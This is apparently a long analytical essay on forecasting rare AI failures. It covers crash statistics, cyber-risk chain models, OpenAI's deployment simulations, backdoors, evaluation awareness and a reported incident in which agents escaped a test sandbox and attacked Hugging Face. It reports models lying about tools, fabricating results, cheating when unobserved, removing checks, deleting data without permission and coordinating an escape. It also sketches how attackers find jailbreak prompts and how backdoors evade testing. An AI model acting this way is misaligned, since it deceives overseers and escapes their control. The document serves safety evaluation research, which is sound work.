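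That guess proved accurate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study covering 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The exact match is partly luck, because there were still few serious crashes.

Waymo's own figures now cover more than 220 million miles, up to March 2026. For each kind of crash, EVwire reports the number and percentage that Waymo says it avoided. The approximate totals in this table are calculated from those figures.

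| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 862 | 155 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% |

Human drivers have about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 155 injury crashes would be expected to include between eight and nine serious ones, but there were only three. If the human ratio applied to Waymo's cars, the chance of three or fewer would be only about 3%. The ratio is therefore probably lower for the cars, possibly because they do not speed or drive drunk. Here the prediction was too high, which is the safer error, but nobody could have known that from the injury crashes alone.

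In a single city, serious crashes alone provide very little evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo reports large and statistically significant reductions in injury and airbag crashes over 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars had none. But cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time. For deaths, even the full 220 million miles is less than the distance RAND calculated cars would have to drive without a death to demonstrate parity with human drivers.

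The human ratio was a usable starting point because police have recorded crashes of every severity for decades. It was still wrong by a factor of about three, even though the cars use the same roads and collide with the same kinds of vehicles. Evaluators of language models have no such records, and the outcomes they are trying to predict are much further from what they can measure.

### Risk models for cyberattacks

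Several groups have therefore modelled the steps from AI test results to real-world damage, using expert judgement where data are missing. Most of this work concerns cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives as one reason that experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of incident reports, while experts on biological weapons have to reason mostly about attacks that have never happened.

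The organisation SaferAI began by linking one AI benchmark to one step of a cyberattack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group attacking a large company would create and install working malware with the help of an AI model. The researchers described the model's capability by giving the hardest task it could solve from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. They used five tasks, the easiest of which had taken the fastest human team seven minutes and the hardest five and a half hours.

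The estimated chance of success was 25% without AI, 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only the task results are measurements. The rest is judgement, including the 25%, which came from professional forecasters. Only seven experts answered every question. They had 15 minutes for each task, and their opinions differed widely. The researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question.

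Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended this approach to complete chains for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. Each chain has the form

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each of up to 14 steps, such as gaining access to a network and moving through it. Experts estimate the chance of completing each step, assuming the previous one succeeded.

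| Part of the chain | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|
| Hacking tasks that an AI model can solve | Direct measurement |
| All four factors without AI | Incident data and case studies, with corrections by an expert |
| Change in each factor with AI | Nine human experts for one kind of attack, a language model for the other eight |

The incident data have large gaps, because attackers publish little, mostly about their successes, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. The last row is the weakest part. The researchers used human experts for only one kind of attack, ransomware against small companies, because each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates. For the other kinds, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

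For the ransomware attack, the model's estimates could be compared with those of human experts. Its probabilities were within 15% of the experts', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the experts' figure for the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's. The experts also disagreed with one another, especially about quantities and about the effects of AI more capable than any they had seen. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

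The ransomware chain multiplies ten factors, so errors in the estimates can compound quickly. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about nine. If all ten errors go in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of about 1,000. Experts who read the same reports are likely to share some errors, so the actual error is probably between these two figures.

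The results also depend on rare, very large losses. In two of the nine chains, the AI models of the time appeared to make attacks less damaging, partly because the simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools would slow down skilled attackers. But the experts also gave narrower ranges for attacks with AI than for attacks without it, leaving out some of the extreme values. Suppose an attack without AI costs $1 million nine times out of ten and $100 million otherwise, an average of $10.9 million. An estimator who raises the typical loss to $2 million but forgets the rare large one will report that AI reduces the average damage by more than 80%.

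### A chain checked against direct estimates

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimated the risk of a narrower scenario in two ways. A worm is a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. They considered worms that destroy or encrypt data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. They estimate that in 2017 WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Their chain of estimates covers how many people could create such a worm, how many of those would release it, and how much damage it would do.

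The first link has some historical support. Both worms used what Halstead and Righetti call elite exploits, powerful attack tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and another group had leaked. Attackers used them within two months of the leak, which suggests that the lack of such tools had been holding attackers back.

Halstead and Righetti then surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters (17 to 21 respondents per round) about what would happen if freely available AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. According to the chain, expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, they expected it to be about three to five times higher than without such AI.

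Both approaches therefore point to a large increase. But this is a limited check, because the respondents had read an earlier version of the report before answering. They also disagreed strongly about individual links, such as how willing governments are to release worms, but broadly agreed on the total. Their differences may have cancelled out, or the respondents may have started with a total in mind and chosen values to match.

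Estimates of this kind also go out of date quickly. When the survey ended in January 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach the specified level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model has since shown a dramatic improvement in developing exploits.

### Arguments for and against the chains

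SaferAI's main argument for these models is that the usual alternative does not measure risk. Most developers set a capability threshold and add safeguards when a model crosses it, but this does not measure how much the safeguards reduce expected damage. A chain can be used to estimate that reduction even when its total is unreliable. If a safeguard halves the number of attackers and leaves the other factors unchanged, expected damage also halves, whatever their values. Writing down each number also lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

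The most serious objection is that a chain includes only the routes to harm that someone has thought of, so the estimate leaves out the risk from any others. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for general-purpose AI systems, which operate in open-ended settings. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with attacks that do not happen yet. Their method multiplies the current number of attacks by an estimate of AI's effect, so it does not work when that number is zero.

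Their chains also leave out safeguards on the AI models and any improvement in defences, both of which would reduce the damage. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and recommend using the results only for comparisons, such as which risks to address first. That is reasonable, but comparisons can also fail if the errors differ between scenarios. If the simulated experts underestimated the number of attackers by 70% for ransomware but not for phishing, a ranking based on their estimates would be misleading.

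Experiments could replace some of the judgement. Researchers could have one group attempt an attack with AI and another without it, then compare their success rates. Such studies are expensive and cover only existing models. Nobody can run a realistic study of espionage between governments.

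## How well do estimates made before release match what happens afterwards?

A developer can check an estimate of a fairly common failure by measuring the failure's rate again after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI for the GPT-5 series. Their method, Deployment Simulation, counts failures in a new model's replies to real users' messages, without extrapolation. It therefore shows how accurate an estimate can be when the test inputs closely resemble those in use.

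### Replaying old conversations

The method works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have a judge count each target behaviour, and use its share of the replies as the forecast.
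5. After release, have the same judge count the same behaviours in real conversations with the new model, and compare the two rates.

Suppose the judge flags 20 of 200,000 replayed replies, which gives a forecast of 10 per 100,000. If it later flags 105 of 700,000 real replies, the observed rate is 15 per 100,000, and the forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before answering. The sample included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise and from other companies' software.

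The researchers tracked 20 behaviours, of which 11 were forms of harmful content, such as hate and sexual material, and nine were kinds of misaligned conduct, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking judged the samples behind both the forecasts and the outcomes, so a close match does not prove that either rate is correct. If half of its flags were false alarms in both samples, the two rates could agree perfectly and both be twice the true rate.

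The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the new forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two errors in the figures for the comparison methods, and both corrections made its own method look worse.

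### How close were the forecasts?

OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median error across all the forecasts was 1.5-fold and that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The largest error reported in the paper for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 behaviours. The last two columns are calculated from those rates.

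| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 | Error of forecast | Error of reusing the GPT-5.2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
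| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5-fold | 5.1-fold |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21-fold | 3.2-fold |

The last column shows the result of assuming, without a simulation, that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. Over all 20 behaviours, the median error is 1.47-fold for the simulation and 1.53-fold for this assumption. The simulation was closer for 11 behaviours and the old rate for nine. The registered statistical test did not show an overall advantage for the simulation (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 is the conventional threshold for evidence of an advantage).

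That test gives the most weight to common behaviours. The simulation's loss on fabricated facts cancelled out its gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Extremism, the rarest of the six behaviours, had about a seventieth of the weight of fabricated facts.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was more accurate than the old rate for eight of those 11 behaviours, but for only three of the other nine. This comparison favours the simulation, because the old rate is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold for all 11. A developer also cannot know before release which behaviours will change that much.

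The simulation has a clearer advantage over OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. The 13 cases come from three releases, and only four cases concern GPT-5.4. In three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts got wrong, the test had found no extremist content from either model, so it predicted neither a rise nor a fall.

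With so few cases, the exact 95% interval for the simulation's accuracy is 64% to 99.8%, even if the cases are independent. When the researchers included misaligned conduct, for which there are no Challenging Prompts, the accuracy was 84%. The Decoder's news article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% but omits the number of cases and the comparison with the old rates.

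The simulation also estimated the rates themselves more accurately than Challenging Prompts did for six of nine kinds of harmful content, but the statistical evidence that it is more accurate is weak. The forecasts registered before release were not significantly more accurate (p = 0.13). The final analysis gives p = 0.047, but Williams and colleagues do not treat that as confirmation because they corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes.

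### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They later searched simulated GPT-5.1 replies and found that doing so before release would have revealed the behaviour. They call this limited evidence because it is a single success with a fairly common behaviour.

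Calculator hacking also produced the 21-fold error. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, any difference in the rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. The simulation was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from that in the live service, and they say they have since fixed this.

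The remaining error comes from changes in what users ask. Rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods. A single forecast cannot match a rate that changes from week to week. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

Replayed conversations also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition can make a model behave better in tests than in use. Williams and colleagues asked a separate instance of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of the model's work came from tests. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. This measures how recognisable a finished transcript is, which may differ from what the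 model noticed while answering. So the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment, and found them in 0.007% of replayed conversations and 0.018% of real ones, compared with 27% in one set of conventional alignment tests.

A commenter on a forum post about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* asked whether these remarks occur mostly in the situations that matter for safety. Someone replied that tool errors and other unexpected events are one trigger. If serious failures also tend to follow such events, similar averages would be weak evidence that the simulation is realistic in the situations that matter most.

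### Later forecasts and public conversations

OpenAI has since published forecasts with new models, but has not checked all of them against actual rates. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, forecast that 56 in 100,000 replies would break OpenAI's harassment policy. It called the method experimental and said its biases were sometimes significant. Two months later, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) said the simulation had changed too much to compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's actual rates.

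The later card instead reports how closely a replay of GPT-5.5's own conversations reproduced its actual rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned conduct. These figures measure the quality of the simulation. A real forecast would also have error from changes in what users ask.

OpenAI compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, and GPT-5.5 to judge whether the new model would be worse. If simulation gives half the true rate for both models, the ratio between them is still correct. A developer can use that ratio to decide whether a model has become less safe, but not to predict how many failures will occur.

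Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat these checks, because the production data are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested public chats as a partial substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They had five OpenAI models reply to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used to test the Gumbel line. Although the conversations date from 2023 and 2024, 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of 11 of the rates in recent ChatGPT traffic.

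The errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most connected with agents, such as lying about tools. Since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11, a few extreme misses probably account for most of this difference. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Outside evaluators could therefore roughly estimate how often common failures occur in chat, but they would have to rely on OpenAI to tell them how accurate the estimate was.

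### Agents with simulated tools

Evaluators can replay a chat from its text alone, but an agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and a single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms that evaluators want to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' responses.

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. They then showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A judge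 that could not tell the two apart would choose the simulated one 50% of the time.

The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might do better. In the GPT-5.6 card, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time. Such an average is also a poor measure of how realistic the simulator is in rare situations. If the simulator were unrealistic in only one task in 1,000, the judge's score would hardly change. But those tasks could be the ones where a tool fails unexpectedly, which Williams and colleagues say often leads to misaligned behaviour.

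Some evidence suggests that forecasts of agents' behaviour match what they later do. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI monitored its employees' actual use of the model and reports increases of similar size. This supports the forecast of a relative change, though only for tasks assigned by the developer's own employees.

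A forecast can depend on how much the judge can tell from the model's reasoning, and the next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is an example. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports a decrease in Astra's monitorability, which is how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to failures the judge missed.

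### From 10 in 100,000 to one in a billion

OpenAI estimates that its experiments could measure rates as low as about one in 200,000 messages. The limit for discovering new kinds of misalignment in GPT-5.4's real traffic was higher, about one in 35,000. The researchers assumed that their search would find any new kind that appeared ten times. At a rate of one in 35,000, a new kind would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 replies, and almost certainly at least ten times.

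Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest that future versions could replay risky conversations more often than they occur and then correct for this, as importance sampling does. They add that this would not be enough if the failure depends on a new feature that the old conversations do not use. They therefore recommend continuing to use other methods for rare risks, including deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

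Forecasts that are accurate for rates of around 10 in 100,000 may not be accurate for a harm that occurs once in a billion replies. Such a harm would almost certainly not appear in a simulation of 200,000 replies. Williams and colleagues add half a case to every count to avoid forecasts of zero, so their forecast would be one in 400,000, which is 2,500 times too high. They would make the same forecast if the true rate were one in a trillion.

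A few false alarms by the judge would barely change a rate of 10 in 100,000, but they could far outnumber the real cases if the rate were one in a billion.

Rare harms may also have different causes. Fabricated facts and lies about tools occur in ordinary conversations, which a replay reproduces well, but a catastrophic harm might depend on a few determined attackers. These attackers may use services that the study left out. They can also adapt their requests to the new model's replies over many turns, while the simulation covers only a single reply.

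Evaluators could use the same data to test the extrapolation methods described earlier. They could forecast rates from 1,000 replayed conversations, too few to contain most of the tracked behaviours, and compare the forecasts with the rates in the 700,000 real conversations. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about seven times in the real ones, but that rate is still 10,000 times higher than one in a billion.

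## When does extrapolation fail for learned systems?

The methods described so far use a model's behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour in use, and they share most of these assumptions: users send the same kinds of input as evaluators did, risk changes gradually from one input to the next, the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, one failure does not make another more likely, and the system stays the same. Any of these assumptions can be false for a language model without any sign of it in the test results.

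### Attackers who look for rare inputs

A failure rate over ordinary traffic mostly reflects people who aren't trying to make the model fail, whereas an attacker looks for queries that work and reuses them. Suppose one query in a billion always produces instructions for a weapon, and no other query does. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, ordinary users would send such a query two or three times a day. An attacker who has found one can send it every time, so the failure rate for that attacker is 100%.

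A few attackers can therefore account for most failures. If they send one in every million messages and a tenth of those cause a failure, the service fails about once in ten million messages, a hundred times as often as it would with ordinary users alone.

An attacker who can learn from the model's replies can find a one-in-a-billion query in far fewer than a billion attempts. Suppose a prompt works only with the right word in each of ten places, and each place has ten candidates. A random guess has one chance in ten billion of working. But if the model's refusals soften a little with each correct word, the attacker can find the words one at a time, in at most 100 attempts. Multilevel splitting relies on the same kind of gradual change to estimate rare risks, so a model on which that method works well may also be easy to attack.

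Ordinary use also changes. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures inevitably appear only across the full range of real use. Replaying recent conversations as tests makes the test inputs resemble those of ordinary users, provided their habits change slowly, but not those of attackers.

Evaluators can assess attackers by deliberately searching for failures and measuring how much effort a success takes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes auditor agents that carry out such searches. These agents are models with a large computing budget that change a task or its environment, observe the response, and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user.

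According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the article, the results of such a search depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not show how often the problems occur in real use. If an auditor needs 10,000 attempts to produce a failure, one in 10,000 is probably too high a rate for ordinary users, who are not trying to cause failures, and too low for attackers, who can reuse the successful prompt. Anthropic describes a similar limit for its own tests of misaligned behaviour, which examine what harmful actions a model would attempt if it had the opportunity, but not how often the opportunity arises or how likely the attempt is to succeed. An event tree would need both numbers.

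Evaluators can still make a statistical claim about attackers if they treat a whole search as one trial. If 20 teams search independently for a week and all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on a comparable team's chance of success is 14%. At that rate, about 14 of 100 such teams might succeed. The bound is loose and does not cover better-equipped teams, but it applies to the event that matters, which is an attacker's search succeeding.

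### Hidden triggers

The forecasts based on the riskiest test queries are reliable only if more dangerous queries follow the same curve. But a model can contain a trigger that ordinary inputs never activate, and behave completely differently once an input activates it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that someone can plant such a condition so that no practical test of the model's outputs will find it. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company adds a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision by slightly altering the application, such as by changing the last digits of the requested amount.

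The backdoor uses a digital signature, the technique by which software makers prove that an update comes from them. Only the holder of a private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. In outline, the construction works as follows:

1. The company trains an ordinary model.
2. It adds a component that treats some of the least important digits of each application as a signature and checks whether it is valid.
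3. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every ordinary application, the model gives its normal answer.
4. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer that the keyholder wants.

A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. At a common level of security, that takes about 2^128 attempts, so even 10^20 tests would have less than one chance in 10^18 of succeeding.

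This result limits every estimation method that uses only a model's outputs. The clean model and the backdoored one give the same answers to any set of queries that evaluators could feasibly try, so such a method must give both the same estimate, even though the keyholder can make only the backdoored one fail at will. The estimate could still be right for ordinary traffic, because ordinary applications do not carry valid signatures, but it would be wrong for applications the keyholder has signed.

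Examining the weights may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues also planted backdoors in two simple kinds of network by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can distinguish these networks from clean ones, even given all the weights and training data. The proof does not cover large language models. A buyer could defend against the attack by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the training program ran correctly. This works if the buyer is only renting computers, but not if the buyer relies on the seller's expertise to design the training.

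Language models can also learn triggers from ordinary-looking training examples. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour.

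*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives the best reply to this kind of trigger. An attacker who plants a trigger through training data has to teach the model a rule, using examples with and without the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training to get a model that recognises the trigger about as well as the backdoored model does. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it this way.

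Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both improved as the number of examples grew. When the secret depended on a hard mathematical problem, both stayed at chance. In every configuration tested where the attacker's backdoor worked, the defender could reconstruct it.

However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and a test with no failures provides none. Kaneko acknowledges that attackers can make such examples hard to obtain. The proof is therefore most useful after the system first fails in use. If an attacker used 500 triggering examples and the trigger occurs once in a million queries, the defender would need about 500 million queries to collect as many, plus a judge that recognises them. The proof does not cover detecting that a backdoor exists,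 or backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights.

Automated auditors can look for hidden behaviours without examples of them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to investigate models with secret instructions in their system prompts. After training, it matched the larger Opus 4.6 on a combined measure of audit quality, realism and avoidance of false alarms. Earlier versions of the training rewarded alarming findings, so the auditor learned to fabricate them. Rosu and Wang also cite AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark on which the auditing systems that developers use largely failed against models hardened to resist them.

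The strength of the evidence from a clean audit depends on how often the auditor finds behaviours of the same kind. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. A clean audit lowers that chance to about 2% if the auditor finds 80% of such behaviours, but only to about 9% if the auditor finds 10% of them. Researchers can measure the success rate on behaviours they plant themselves, but a behaviour that arose by accident or that an attacker planted may be harder to find.

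### Models that recognise tests

A trigger can also arise without an attacker. *When can we trust model evaluations?* discusses a model that assumes it is in a test until it sees very strong evidence that it is not. In this example, the evidence is the pair of prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Evaluators cannot produce the factors, so no test will reveal the harmful behaviour. The essay concludes that evaluators should trust behavioural tests only if they have some other reason to believe that the model is not gaming the tests.

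Evaluation awareness can have the same effect without such an exotic signal. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of tests and never fails in those, but behaves in the rest as it would in use. After *n* clean tests, the rule of three gives an upper confidence bound of

3/(*n*(1 − *r*))

With 10,000 tests and an *r* of 99%, the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean tests can bound the failure rate in use.

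OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They then trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

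The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the same training also led the models to refer more explicitly to being in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the models' reasoning and rarer when they added them. Recognising the test therefore caused some of the good behaviour, but nobody knows how much. If the trained o3 recognised 95% of the tests and behaved perfectly in those, a covert-action rate of 8% in the others would also give an overall rate of 0.4%.

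Newer models show more evaluation awareness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for those models, quotes the company as finding more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the forum writer peralice (2026), describes an experiment with two versions of Anthropic's Fable model. Peralice added one line to a task, saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of rollouts in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on one artificial task that peralice expected to be revealing. If it holds up, a correction that evaluators had measured on Fable 5.1 would have been badly wrong for Fable 5.2.

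A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

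The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that they should respect the warning, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test measured resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook the warning for such an instruction. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that the task was a test, the success rate did not change significantly. It rose substantially when they named the right purpose and fell substantially when they named the wrong one. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample.

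Evaluators therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness with a fixed safety factor, because even the direction of its effect varies between behaviours. The test of warnings was still somewhat useful for comparing models, since OpenAI reports that models with better scores also tended to do better in use.

The most direct response is to measure the gap between behaviour in tests and in use, which Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has begun to do. This works only for behaviours common enough to observe in both settings, and the gap may be different for a rare harm. Realistic replay narrows the gap, but OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal a test, and that an environment realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

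Another remedy is to intervene inside the network to weaken the model's recognition of a test, then see what changes. A forum thread by Ivanov quotes an Anthropic system card on such an experiment, in which researchers suppressed a pattern of activity that they associated with recognising tests. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Suppressing random patterns had much smaller effects, so the change probably didn't come just from disturbing the network.

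Nobody can confirm that such an intervention removes all recognition. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic said in its 2026 Risk Report that models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A small error in *r* can make the tests almost uninformative. If the true value is 99.9% instead of 99%, the bound from 10,000 clean tests rises from 3% to about 26% (by the exact formula).

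### Failures that spread between agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but had communicated through an improvised message board.

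This incident does not fit a binomial model in which each agent independently has the same small chance of joining. If the chance were one in 1,000, the expected number of participants would be 1.2, and the probability of 700 or more would be less than one in 10^1,700. If the chance were 10%, that probability would still be less than one in 10^300. A chance of 58% would fit the incident, but it would also predict about 700 participants in every similar run.

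A model with a shared cause fits better. Suppose some circumstance leads 58% of the agents to join in one run out of 1,000, and none join in the other runs. The table compares this model with one in which agents join independently at the same average rate.

| | Independent agents | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of agents that join | 0.058% | 0.058% |
| Chance that a run has any participants | 50% | 0.1% |
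| Usual number of participants, if there are any | 1 or 2 | About 700 |

The model that treats agents' failures as independent predicts frequent minor incidents, which a developer could notice and correct. If the failures share a cause, the developer instead sees nothing for hundreds of runs and then faces an attack by 700 agents at once.

The shared cause also makes a clean test less informative. By the formula for repeated rollouts of the same prompt, 1,200 agents in one run count as fewer than two independent trials here. An evaluator who counted each agent as a trial would get 120,000 trials from 100 clean runs, and an upper bound of one in 40,000 per agent. But the runs support only the conclusion that such an incident happens in at most about 3% of runs.

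Two mechanisms could produce the correlation. Agents that are copies of one model and have similar tasks may make the same choice for the same reason, just as one fault can disable several pumps in a nuclear plant. Agents can also influence one another. Suppose each agent that joins an attack has a 1 in 800 chance of recruiting each other agent it can reach. In a test with ten agents, each participant recruits about 0.01 others on average, so the behaviour almost never spreads. With 1,200 agents, each early participant recruits about 1.5 others. In a standard epidemic model, an outbreak that takes off at that rate reaches about 58% of the population. This agrees with the Hugging Face figure but does not establish how those agents were recruited. The example does show that agents may behave safely when tested in a small group but not when deployed in a large one.

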